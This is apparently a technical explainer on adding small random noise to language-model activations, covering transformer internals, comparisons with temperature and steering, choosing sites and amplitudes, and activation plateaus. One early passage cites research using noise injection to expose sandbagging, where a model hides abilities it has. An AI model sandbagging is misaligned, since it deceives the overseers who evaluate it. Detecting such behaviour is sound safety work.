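# Adding small noise to the activations of language models: exploration, behaviour and reliability

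## What it means to add noise inside a language model

Activation noise is a set of random numbers added to a language model's internal values while the model is running. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists over dozens of steps, and ends with a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The lists in the middle are the activations. The noise changes these lists, usually by a little, but doesn't change the prompt or the weights (the billions of numbers set during training).

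People add noise to a model's activations for three purposes. The first is to make its outputs more varied. Khalid, Shapsough and Zualkernan (2026), in *Noise Steering for Controlled Text Generation*, added noise to small language models to get stories with different plots for Arabic reading tests. The second is to estimate uncertainty, by running the same question under several samples of noise and checking how often the answers agree. The third is to look for abilities that a model has but does not show. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) does this, although it adds the noise to the weights instead.

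### One token's path through a transformer

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. If the prompt is "Write a metaphor about time" and the model has so far answered "Time is a", the next word depends on how the layers process the last token, "a".

It starts with a lookup. The model has a table with one row of d numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and the row for "a" is that token's embedding. In the older model GPT-2 XL, d is 1,600; larger models use several thousand. From here on the token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the rule in one line, which in plain notation is

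h(l) = h(l−1) + A(l) + M(l)

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l, A(l) is the output of that layer's attention block, and M(l) is the output of its MLP block.

Attention moves information between tokens. For the token "a", each of a layer's many attention heads assigns a weight to "a" and to every token before it, with the weights summing to one. The head multiplies those tokens' vectors by learned matrices and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. Any information about "metaphor" or "time" in the vector at "a" gets there this way. The MLP, or feed-forward network, handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to d numbers.

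Modern models also normalize the vector before each block (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The block works on this rescaled copy, while the stream keeps its original size. The same amount of noise therefore has more effect when added to a short vector than to a long one, so researchers often set the noise in proportion to the activation.

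After the last layer, L, the model normalizes once more and multiplies by an "unembedding" matrix U. That gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p = softmax(U · norm(h(L)))

A sampler then draws one token from p, say "river", and appends it to the text. The process repeats with "river" as the newest token.

An "activation" is any vector that the model computes for one token at one layer, including h(l), A(l) and M(l). Ferrando and colleagues call this a "representation", and many papers call it a "hidden state".

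### Where the noise enters

The basic intervention is a single addition:

h' = h + e, with e drawn from N(0, s²I)

Each of the d entries of e is an independent random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. A sample of the whole vector e is called a noise draw, and a researcher who records the random seed can reproduce it exactly. The model then continues its computation with h' in place of h.

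Noise can be added at several points in the model. Khalid and colleagues try adding it to the embedding of each newly generated token, the output of the attention block, and the residual stream after a full layer. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, perturb the attention and MLP outputs in every layer, for the tokens of one chosen sentence.

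What happens next follows from the addition rule. If the noise joins the stream after layer l, then at the top of the stack

h'(L) = h(L) + e + (the changes in all later blocks' outputs)

The noise stays in the residual stream to the end because nothing erases it. But every later block receives a slightly different input and gives a slightly different output, which may amplify the noise or partly cancel it. When the noise is small, the net effect is often close to zero, since many activations sit on plateaus where small changes barely alter the output. The noise also affects later tokens, because they attend to the perturbed one. If it changes which word the model produces, the model generates every following word from a different text.

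*Deep Random Micro-Glitch Sampling*, a hobby project from January 2024, describes a sampling method in which all the randomness comes from perturbing vectors inside the layers. It rotates the vectors through a small random angle, whereas the formula above adds a random vector, and then takes the most likely token. The argument for perturbing the earlier layers is that later ones may be able to correct the perturbation.

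### Temperature, prompts, weights and steering

Four other interventions can change how a model responds to "Write a metaphor about time", and it's easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

Temperature is the commonest. It is a number τ that divides every logit z before the softmax:

P(v) = exp(z(v)/τ) / Σ exp(z(k)/τ), where the sum runs over all tokens k

Suppose that only three words can follow "Time is a", with logits 5 for "river", 3 for "thief" and 2 for "glacier". At temperature τ = 1, their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. At τ = 2, they are about 63%, 23% and 14%. The distribution is flatter, but "river" remains the most likely word at any positive temperature. Activation noise changes the logits themselves, so it can make "thief" the most likely word. Khalid and colleagues note that temperature acts on the final logits and leaves the embeddings, attention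 patterns and intermediate vectors unchanged.

Temperature sampling is also mathematically equivalent to adding noise. Drawing from the softmax at temperature τ is the same as adding an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution, multiplied by τ, to each logit and choosing the largest. Unlike activation noise, this noise is added separately for each candidate word and after the last layer, so no later computation can reduce its effect.

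Changing the prompt changes the activations indirectly, through the input tokens. For example, someone might ask for a metaphor about time "drawing inspiration from an unexpected domain", or paste a random string in front of the request. The added instruction carries meaning that the model can use, and the model processes even a random string as text.

Weight noise is random numbers added to the model's parameters, most of which are in matrices. A matrix W turns an input x into Wx. Adding noise E to the matrix gives (W + E)x = Wx + Ex, so weight noise changes the activations by Ex, which depends on x. Two tokens with similar inputs get similar perturbations, and the same input gets the same perturbation until the experimenter draws a new E. Weight noise also affects every token in the prompt and answer. Activation noise doesn't depend on the input, and the experimenter can restrict it to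 a single token. A positive result with weight noise is therefore a reason to try activation noise, but it doesn't show that activation noise would have the same effect.

A steering vector is a fixed direction added to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen way. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) build steering vectors from pairs of prompts. For example, they run the model on "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", subtract the second set of activations from the first, multiply the difference by a strength c, and add it to the residual stream during a new prompt. The model would then probably use wedding imagery even in a metaphor about time.

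Steering changes an activation h to h + cv, while adding noise changes it to h + e. The two differ in how far they move h along a particular direction. A noise vector with d entries has a length of about s√d, but its component along any one direction chosen in advance is only about s. With d = 4,096, the component along the weddings direction is about a sixty-fourth of the vector's length, and it is as likely to point away from weddings as towards them. A steering vector of the same length lies entirely along that direction. A borderline case arises when an experimenter draws e once and adds it to every token in every run, which makes it a steering vector with a random direction.

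### Exploration, and why temperature may not supply it

Exploration means producing different lines of reasoning, answers or actions across attempts at the same task. Much of the interest in activation noise comes from a complaint that temperature sampling can change a model's wording without changing its ideas. For example, it can produce both "Time is a river that carries us all" and "Time flows past like a river", which express the same idea.

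Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each at temperature 1.0. The answers fell into two groups, a large one around rivers and a smaller one around weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and labelled what each answer compared time to. Of 750 answers, 80.5% used a river, but they dispute the rest of the earlier paper's account. The remaining comparisons formed a long tail (sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers), and time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. The river is also among the oldest human metaphors for time, and without a matched set of human answers we can't tell whether the models' answers are less varied than people's.

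If the alternatives in that tail already turn up under the ordinary prompt, an intervention at run time, such as noise, could plausibly bring them out more often. But Schaeffer and colleagues raised their measures of diversity just by rewording the request, so any method that changes the activations has a simpler alternative.

Raising the temperature is not enough to ensure that a model tries different actions, partly because it adds randomness one token at a time. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) studies models that play text games, where "open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box" differ by one word but lead to different places, while a sample with quite different wording may still amount to the same move.

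Raising the temperature doesn't guarantee more varied texts. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows that raising it separately at each step, as practically everyone does, can lower the entropy (the total uncertainty) of the whole output. Suppose 90% of answers open with a word that leaves a hundred equally likely continuations, and 10% open with a word that leaves exactly one. The total entropy is about 6.4 bits. At temperature 2, the split between the two openings becomes 75% to 25%, so more answers have only one possible continuation, and the total drops to about 5.8 bits. Real models are more complicated, but *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) also found no steady rise in the diversity of ideas across five temperatures from 0 to 2.0, and at 2.0 the conversations became less coherent.

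*Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (Zhang, Xin and Zhong, 2026) classifies ways to make a model's outputs vary. It writes each output as y = G(x, z), where x is the prompt and z is any extra information that varies between outputs. Temperature sampling has no z, so every answer comes from the same distribution. The paper doesn't classify activation noise, but a noise draw would fit its description of a z that carries no meaning about the content, such as a random string in the prompt.

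A z of that kind might still help, for a reason given in *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). To give varied answers through output sampling alone, a model must compute next-word probabilities for the river, thief and glacier answers all at once and blend them. It should be easier to settle on one hidden plan first and then compute words for that plan, and randomness near the input could determine which plan. Their method trains models with a random string in front of each example, and *PRISM* (2026) similarly trains with Gaussian noise on the embeddings of special tokens, so that the noise comes to select among valid answers. A model trained without noise has had no reason to learn to use it this way. Experiments are needed to show whether random changes to its activations select a different plan or only change the wording.

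### Where the idea came from

Researchers were adding random disturbances to neural networks long before chatbots existed. The best-known form is dropout, a training method that Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues introduced in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). Each time the network sees a training example, every hidden unit has a 50% chance of being left out, so no unit can rely on particular others. At test time all the units are present, and their outgoing weights are halved to compensate. Hinton and colleagues also describe dropout as a computationally efficient way to average over a huge number of different networks that share their weights.

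Dropout, as used today, zeroes each entry with probability p and multiplies the survivors by 1/(1−p). This keeps the average unchanged, as zero-mean Gaussian noise does, but dropout disturbs large entries more than small ones, while Gaussian noise with a fixed s disturbs all entries equally. Gaussian noise on activations has also been used as a regularizer, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. Fornasiere and colleagues cite work on this by Camuto and colleagues from 2020. Both kinds of noise are usually on during training and off afterwards. Most of the experiments on language models instead apply noise to a finished model that may never have trained with it.

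The link to exploration comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The standard way to make the program explore was to have it occasionally act at random. Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, called this "dithering" and argued that such unconnected random actions rarely produce a new strategy. They put noise in the network's weights instead and let training adjust the amount. Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017), in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, published a simpler version in the same month, which draws one Gaussian perturbation of the weights at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. The program then responds the same way to the same situation throughout the episode, so each episode tests one consistent change in behaviour. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore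 with Parameter-Space Noise*, have since applied this to training language models on reasoning problems, with one perturbation of the weights for each full attempt at a solution.

Their reasoning doesn't automatically apply to activations. Drawing a new e at every token is still dithering, only deeper inside the model. Keeping one draw fixed through an answer restores some of the consistency that motivated the 2017 papers, but it pushes every token in the same arbitrary direction.

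## Choosing where, when and how strongly to add noise

The standard deviation of Gaussian noise isn't enough to describe an experiment, because the effect of the noise depends on the model. A standard deviation of 0.05 is too small for Qwen3-32B to detect, but it is five times the most that Llama3.1-8B can tolerate before it starts getting easy questions wrong. The effect also depends on which vectors receive the noise, which tokens they belong to, and whether each token gets a new draw.

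The usual tool for adding noise is a forward hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen part of the network finishes and can replace that part's output. The code is short, and most of the work is deciding where, when and how strongly to add the noise.

### Embeddings, block outputs and normalization layers

The earliest place to add noise is a token's embedding, before any layer has processed it. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) perturbs the prompt embeddings in GPT-2 and sets the noise scale to a multiple of the standard deviation of all the numbers in the embedding table. Anyone with the weights can compute this standard deviation without running the model.

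Inside a layer, the noise can go into the output of the attention block or the MLP block. Despite its name, Khalid and colleagues' "attention-logit noise" is added to the attention block's finished output, just before it joins the residual stream. *Deep Random Micro-Glitch Sampling* can also perturb the queries, keys and values inside the attention block. Noise on the queries or keys changes how much weight a head gives to each token, and noise on the values changes the vectors that the head adds up using those weights.

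Whether noise is added to attention or to the MLP may not matter much once the amount is tuned for each. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) used noise to flag wrong answers, and scored the method by the chance that a wrong answer looks less certain than a right one. On commonsense questions, the score was 67.6% without noise, 70.0% with noise in the MLP and 69.1% with it in attention. The best amount for attention was the smallest they tried.

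Noise can also be added to the full block output, which is the residual stream after a layer has added both its contributions. This was the safest site in the story study, because noise there never made a model degenerate into gibberish, whereas noise in the embeddings did so in every story from one small model, Phi-4-mini.

However, the ranking of sites may partly reflect differences in relative amplitude (s divided by the RMS of the vector that receives the noise). Khalid and colleagues describe a single rule for setting the amount of noise, based on the size of block outputs, and the vectors at the other sites are smaller. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that the residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B grows rapidly with depth, while the attention and MLP outputs grow more slowly. An s that is mild for the residual stream in the middle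 layers could therefore be severe for an embedding.

*QeRL* (2025), a method for training models by reinforcement learning with 4-bit weights, puts the noise in the normalization layers. It adds a random number z(i) to the learned scale w(i) that RMSNorm applies to each entry x(i):

output(i) = (w(i) + z(i)) · x(i) / RMS(x)

The noise is proportional to x(i), so larger entries get more noise. Strictly speaking, this is weight noise, because w is a parameter. *QeRL* argues that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to multiplicative noise, so it starts with a standard deviation of only 0.01.

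### Which layers

Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer for the earlier tokens of a maths problem and measured how the computation changed for later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had hardly any effect, except for a few layers at the very top. But the late layers mattered as much as the early ones for predicting the current token. Skipping a layer is a much cruder intervention than adding noise, and most of these tests used ten examples. Still, the results are a reason to expect noise in late layers to change mainly the next word, and noise in early layers to be more likely to change how the text develops.

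Reports on how much noise early layers tolerate seem to conflict. *Deep Random Micro-Glitch Sampling*, a hobby project, says they tolerate quite a lot, but Liu and colleagues had to use less noise there. Their best amounts for the 32-layer Llama-2-7B-chat were 0.05 in the upper layers and 0.01 in the middle and lower ones. The reports probably differ because the hobby project measures noise as an angle, relative to the activation vector, while Liu and colleagues measure it in absolute units. Where the residual-stream vector is short, a small absolute amount of noise is large relative to it.

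Another way to choose layers is to measure how much noise changes their activations. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) runs the same text with and without noise and computes a signal-to-noise ratio for each layer, which is the average size of the clean activations divided by the average change. It then adds noise to a few layers with the highest or lowest ratios. Neither choice was consistently better. Llama-1B had its best maths score with noise in the highest-ratio layers, while Mistral-7B had its best score on a set of hard reasoning tasks with noise in the lowest-ratio layers.

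*Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a separate amount of noise for each position, in proportion to how strongly the output there reacts to small changes. It adds the most noise where the model is most sensitive because the goal is to train that sensitivity away. Someone adding noise to a model that is already trained would probably want to add the least noise at those positions.

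### Which tokens, and for how long

Khalid and colleagues add noise only while the model is generating, so that it doesn't corrupt the instructions in the prompt. Fornasiere and colleagues instead perturb one sentence of the prompt and read a one-word answer. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* perturbs the prompt and then generates deterministically, so for a given prompt the noise draw alone determines the answer.

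Changing a single activation can be enough to alter how a model answers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies models that normally give an answer within a few tokens, without working it out. Rotating only the activation from which generation starts, towards a direction associated with solving problems, was enough to make the models compute the answer. Rotating every later activation as well overrode that computation. The direction was carefully chosen, so random noise at the same position may do nothing useful. The rotation also had to be large, because rotating halfway or less left the models answering as before.

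Noise can affect later tokens even after it stops, because the model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Noise at one layer changes the keys and values that every higher layer computes for that token, and the changed versions stay in the cache. If noise is added to the first 50 tokens and then stopped, token 51 still attends to 50 perturbed tokens. *Deep Random Micro-Glitch Sampling* includes a function that periodically recomputes the cache without noise, but reports that this was unnecessary in practice.

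Khalid and colleagues reduce the noise gradually, so that the model can vary the opening of a story and then follow the rules more closely. At generated token t the standard deviation is s(t) = s · δ(t), where

δ(t) = ½ · (1 + cos(π · min(t, T) / T))

T is the token at which the noise reaches zero. With T = 100, the noise is at full strength at the start, 85% at token 25, half at token 50 and 15% at token 75. T has to suit the length of the text, and these stories were supposed to be at most 60 words long. The paper gives the schedule in two forms, one of which multiplies the previous token's standard deviation by δ(t), so the reductions compound. With T = 100, this form would leave about 25% of the noise at token 25 and almost none at token 50.

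Their other scheme makes the noise depend on attention. It rests on the idea that a model is most likely to produce something formulaic when its attention heads concentrate on very few tokens. For each head in a layer, they take the largest weight it gives to any token, average these over the heads to get φ, and set

s(t) = s(max) · φ

The noise is proportional to each head's largest attention weight, averaged across heads, so an average of 90% sets the noise to 90% of its ceiling. Khalid and colleagues call this method Attention Entropy Noise Injection (AENI), and it removed nearly all of the gibberish that fixed attention noise had produced. But AENI reaches the ceiling only when every head puts all its weight on one token, so it tends to add less noise than a fixed amount set at that ceiling. A comparison with fixed noise of the same average strength is needed to show that the timing matters.

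### A new draw for each token, or one for the whole answer

Noise drawn separately for each token partly averages out in attention. If an attention head spreads its weight evenly over 100 tokens whose values carry independent noise, the noise in the average is only a tenth as large as in each value. If the same noise is added to all 100 values, the head passes it on at full strength.

Liu and colleagues use one noise draw for a whole answer and make a new draw for the next. Adding the same vector to an MLP's output at every token is equivalent to changing the MLP's bias, a constant that many networks add after multiplying by a matrix. Each answer therefore comes from a slightly different model, which is what they want for estimating uncertainty. Activation noise is equivalent to weight noise in this case, but it is more efficient because the computer can generate many answers in one batch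 with a different draw for each. Changing the weights directly would require a separate run for every version of the model.

They also use the same draw in every layer they perturb, because independent draws would partly cancel as the residual stream adds them up. On maths problems, a shared draw raised their detection score from 76.5% to 82.7%, and independent draws raised it to 80.2%. The difference may be due to the strength of the total noise. Over n layers, a shared draw adds up to n times its size, and independent draws to only about √n times. With the eight or nine layers used here, the shared noise is about three times as strong, so the comparison doesn't show that sharing is better in itself, and independent draws might have scored as well with more noise.

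A held draw acts as a random steering vector, so it can be harmful. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) tried steering four models towards particular tasks along random directions. When the target was a set of maths problems, Gaussian directions lowered accuracy averaged over 11 tasks by 11 to 13 percentage points. That experiment used strengths meant to change behaviour, so small noise should reduce accuracy less. But a held draw is more likely than fresh noise to make a whole answer go wrong, and an experiment should use many draws before drawing conclusions about any of them.

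### Gaussian noise, dropout or rotation

The shape of the distribution seems to matter little as long as it has no long tails. Liu and colleagues mainly use uniform noise between 0 and a maximum, and got nearly the same results from bounded Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance (72.6% against 72.8%). Centring the noise on zero also made little difference. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026), which works with diffusion models that refine a whole text at once, also found Gaussian and uniform noise similar, but Laplace noise, which has more extreme values, gave mostly degenerate text. That test was small, and the amount of noise could partly explain the result, because Laplace noise has twice the variance of Gaussian noise at the same scale parameter.

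Dropout needs a conversion before anyone can compare it with Gaussian noise. At rate p, the variance it gives an entry x is x² · p/(1−p), so over the whole vector

relative amplitude = √(p / (1−p))

A dropout rate of 1% corresponds to a relative amplitude of 0.10, and 3% to about 0.175. When Liu and colleagues applied 1% dropout to the upper MLP layers, accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 70.1% to 67.5%, but it was 70.8% with additive noise. They suspect that dropout destroys information that additive noise only blurs.

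A rotation changes an activation's direction and keeps its length:

h' = |h| · (cos θ · a + sin θ · u)

Here a is the direction of h, u is a random direction at right angles to a, and θ is the angle. *Deep Random Micro-Glitch Sampling* advises against angles much larger than 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees), which corresponds to a relative amplitude of 0.10.

Thinking in angles makes sense because normalization makes the next block's computation depend far more on the vector's direction than on its size, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) also found that vector lengths clustered in a narrow range in 18 models, and that most of the variation was in direction.

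Length-matched random vectors are also a useful control. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) copied activations from runs with step-by-step reasoning into runs where the model had to answer at once. Many of these activations led to the right answer. When the researchers replaced those activations with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still led to the right answer. So even when an activation is well chosen, some of its benefit can come simply from disturbing the model.

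### Setting the amount

Khalid and colleagues scale the noise to each model. They run the model without noise and record the output of nearly every layer, leaving out the first and last, while it generates text. For each layer they compute the RMS of these vectors, and then set

s = 0.175 · (median of the layers' RMS values)

The median keeps one or two unusual layers from distorting the result. However, every layer then gets the same s, and the stream grows with depth. If the RMS is 0.25 in an early layer, 1 in the middle and 4 near the end, the relative amplitude is 0.70, 0.175 and 0.04. A researcher who wants equal relative amplitudes can instead scale the noise to each token's own vector, as *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) does:

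h' = h + ρ · RMS(h) · z, with z drawn from N(0, I)

Here ρ is the relative amplitude, the size of the noise divided by the size of the activation. The paper tests values from 0.03 to 10.

Fornasiere and colleagues added noise to the attention and MLP outputs of every layer, and the ranges they measured show why some scaling of this kind is necessary. The lower limit is the largest amount of noise at which a model still couldn't tell which of two sentences they had perturbed. The upper limit is the largest amount at which it still answered at least 95% of simple questions about the sentences correctly. The last column shows the dropout rates after the conversion above.

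| Model | Gaussian noise, s | Dropout rate, p | Relative amplitude of the dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 0.006–0.014 | 0.14–0.68 | 0.40–1.46 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.003–0.010 | 0.06–0.46 | 0.25–0.92 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001–0.004 | 0.10–0.52 | 0.33–1.04 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.02–0.08 | 0.26–0.66 | 0.59–1.39 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.05–0.10 | 0.10–0.46 | 0.33–0.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10–0.22 | 0.18–0.54 | 0.47–1.08 |
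| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.009–0.04 | 0.012–0.52 | 0.11–1.04 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.14–0.27 | 0.36–0.86 | 0.75–2.48 |

The lowest useful value for Qwen3-32B is ten times the highest for Llama3.1-8B. The useful ranges for Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B don't overlap, even though the two models are from the same family. Across all eight models, the upper limits for Gaussian noise differ by a factor of almost 70, but those for dropout, expressed as relative amplitudes, differ by a factor of less than three. Dropout noise scales with the activations, so most of the variation between models probably comes from the size of their activations, which depends on details of design and training. *Peri-LN* (2025), for example, shows that activations grow much more with depth when a model normalizes only the inputs to its blocks than when it also normalizes their outputs.

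These limits aren't recommendations for generating text. The perturbed sentences were only about 15 tokens long, and the questions were trivial. At a relative amplitude of 1, a model that can say which sentence was about animals may not be able to write a story or solve an equation.

Tuning the amount of noise can help even with scaling. Liu and colleagues raised the score on maths problems from 76.5% to 79.9% when they set one relative amount per model, and to 82.7% when they tuned the amount for each dataset.

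A single huge entry can also inflate the RMS, making it a poor guide to the size of the other entries. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes single entries that grow enormous without much altering what the next block computes. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries and an RMS of 1, but one entry is 50. The other entries then have an RMS of only 0.62, and noise with s = 0.175 is 0.28 of their size. Khadangi and colleagues instead scale their noise by the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of an entry from the median, which one huge entry barely affects. They also multiply the noise by a factor that rises with the model's uncertainty about the next token, which is roughly the opposite of AENI's rule.

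### What 0.175 means in 4,096 dimensions

An activation with 4,096 entries and an RMS of 1 has a length of √4,096 = 64. Gaussian noise with s = 0.175 has a length of about 0.175 × 64 = 11.2. In so many dimensions, a random vector is almost exactly at right angles to any given vector, so the noise turns the activation by about arctan(11.2/64), or 10 degrees, and makes it only 1.5% longer. At this size, there's little practical difference between adding Gaussian noise and rotating the activation.

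The noise's component along any one direction is still only about 0.175. If the activation had a component of 10 along the weddings direction, the noise would change it to perhaps 9.8 or 10.2. Noise can therefore have a sizeable norm and still leave most of what the model represents nearly intact.

But a model may be sensitive to many directions, and the noise will by chance have a large component along some of them. Among 100,000 directions, roughly the number of tokens in a modern vocabulary, the largest component would be about 0.8.

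### Small amounts in many layers

The example so far covers one injection. Suppose instead that an experimenter adds independent noise with s = 0.175 to 30 layers of a 32-layer model whose activations have an RMS of 1. Independent random vectors add in squares, the same arithmetic that *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses to explain why the residual stream grows with depth. If every injection passed through the later layers unchanged, the total noise would be

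0.175 × √30 ≈ 0.96

That is nearly as large as the activation and would turn the vector by 44 degrees instead of 10. With one shared draw, the total would be 0.175 × 30 = 5.25, more than five times the activation. Liu and colleagues, who share their draws, reduced the amount to 0.005 when they perturbed all 32 layers. The limits in the table are also per injection. Llama3.1-8B has 32 layers with two sites each, so with independent draws, noise at its upper limit of 0.010 would add up to about 0.08.

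"Low amplitude" therefore has to refer to the whole network. The sum is only a reference point, since later layers may shrink or amplify the noise. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) reports both effects in looped models, which run the same layers several times. The effect of the noise grew in designs that simply carry the activation forward from one pass to the next, and shrank in designs that read the original input again on every pass.

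*Rectified Looped Transformer* measures the total effect of the noise by running the same text with and without it and averaging the distance between the two final activations. The text has to be identical in both runs, because once the model chooses a different word, the distance reflects the new word as well as the noise.

### A setup procedure

1. Start with the full block output, leave the prompt clean, and add noise only to newly generated tokens. Try early and late layers separately before combining them.
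2. Run the model without noise on the kind of text the experiment will use, and record the RMS at every chosen site. Look for single huge entries.
3. Pick a total relative amplitude and divide it among the n injections, by √n for independent draws and by n for a shared one. A total of 0.175 over 30 layers comes to 0.032 or 0.006 per layer.
4. Decide whether to renew the noise at each token or each answer. Give it its own random number generator, so that it doesn't disturb the sampling of tokens, and record the seeds.
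5. Set the amplitude to zero and check that the output is identical to the ordinary model's.
6. Measure the change in the final activations on a fixed text, then increase the amplitude in steps (0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1) until the output breaks down.
7. Report the site, layers, tokens, distribution, renewal and any decay, with the relative amplitude per injection and the measured total.

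## How a transformer responds to small perturbations

Small noise in an early layer usually makes almost no difference to a model's next-word probabilities, because the later layers shrink it. The same noise can still change the model's answer, because two candidate words are occasionally so close in probability that the remaining noise determines which one the model picks.

### Activation plateaus

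The basic experiment uses GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran it on ten-token snippets of web text. They took the last token's residual-stream vector just before the second layer, rotated it by a growing angle in a random direction, and ran the remaining layers. They measured the effect with the KL divergence between the new next-token probabilities and the original ones, which is zero when the two are identical. The divergence barely changed until the angle reached 40 degrees, and this flat stretch is called an activation plateau.

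In the same test on artificial activations, drawn at random from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the effect rose immediately as the perturbation grew. So small perturbations have little effect only around the activations that real text produces.

A 40-degree turn corresponds to Gaussian noise with a relative amplitude of about 0.84, nearly five times the 0.175 that Khalid and colleagues used. But the thirty independent injections in the earlier example added up to a 44-degree turn, just past the 40-degree edge. The experiment also perturbed only one token at one layer, so it's weak evidence about noise added to every token at every layer.

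The edge comes sooner by another measure. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) moved activations of the same model in a straight line and recorded where the final layer changed fastest. The average distance was about 26 towards a random point and about 21 towards the activation from another real text. The activations have a typical length of 56, so these are relative amplitudes of about 0.47 and 0.37.

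### What lies beyond the edge

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked at the space between two plateaus. They took two prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". Call the last token's activations after the first layer A and B. The researchers replaced A with

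h(α) = A + α · (B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final layer's output moved from the original. For this pair the output stayed near its starting point, jumped, and then stayed near the output for the second prompt. When the prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed gradually instead. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream is divided into stable regions with sharp boundaries, and that prompts with similar meanings tend to share one.

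They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and later in training. In untrained models the output changed almost linearly, so the flatness is learned. In the larger Qwen2 models, even similar prompts began to show a jump, perhaps because a more capable model makes finer distinctions. If that's right, a larger model might be less affected by small noise but also have more boundaries that noise could push its activations across.

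Random noise that pushes an activation off its plateau probably moves it to the kind of artificial activation that has no plateau around it, where further small changes keep altering the output. In 768 dimensions, a random direction is very unlikely to point towards the activation for some other sensible text, so the noise probably won't reach the middle of another plateau. This is a reason to expect only a narrow range of amplitudes between noise that does nothing and noise that produces gibberish.

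### Depth, MLPs and normalization

In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, each layer flattens the plateaus a little more and sharpens the boundary between them. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, showed this by varying both the layer where they changed the activation and the layer where they measured the result. The number of layers in between mattered most, although early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones. The effect of noise added in an early layer should therefore be closer to all-or-nothing, because the later layers either absorb the noise or turn it into a large change. Noise added near the top passes through fewer layers that can shrink it, so more of it reaches the logits directly.

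Shinkle and Heimersheim also traced the plateaus to the MLPs. When they held the outputs of all the attention blocks at their average while the activation moved from A to B, the plateaus hardly changed. When they held the MLP outputs fixed instead, the plateaus disappeared. The MLPs also reacted weakly to small changes inside a plateau and strongly at its boundary.

The researchers repeated the test on a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm and got almost identical curves, so normalization is not necessary to produce them. However, that version was made by removing LayerNorm from the ordinary model and then fine-tuning it, so its MLPs may have learned to do some of what LayerNorm did. In the ordinary model, LayerNorm probably amplifies noise near the boundaries, where the residual-stream vector was shorter.

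Theory agrees that the architecture alone doesn't produce plateaus. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, study how similar a layer's outputs are when its inputs X and Y are related by

Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) · Z

where X and Z are independent Gaussian noise and ρ is the correlation between the two inputs. For the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, the average product of the two outputs is

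(1/2π) · (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ · (π − arccos ρ))

Dividing by the value at ρ = 1, which is ½, gives the cosine similarity of the outputs from a wide layer with random weights. An untrained layer like this hardly shrinks small noise. Two inputs 10 degrees apart produce outputs 9.8 degrees apart, while two inputs 60 degrees apart produce outputs about 52 degrees apart.

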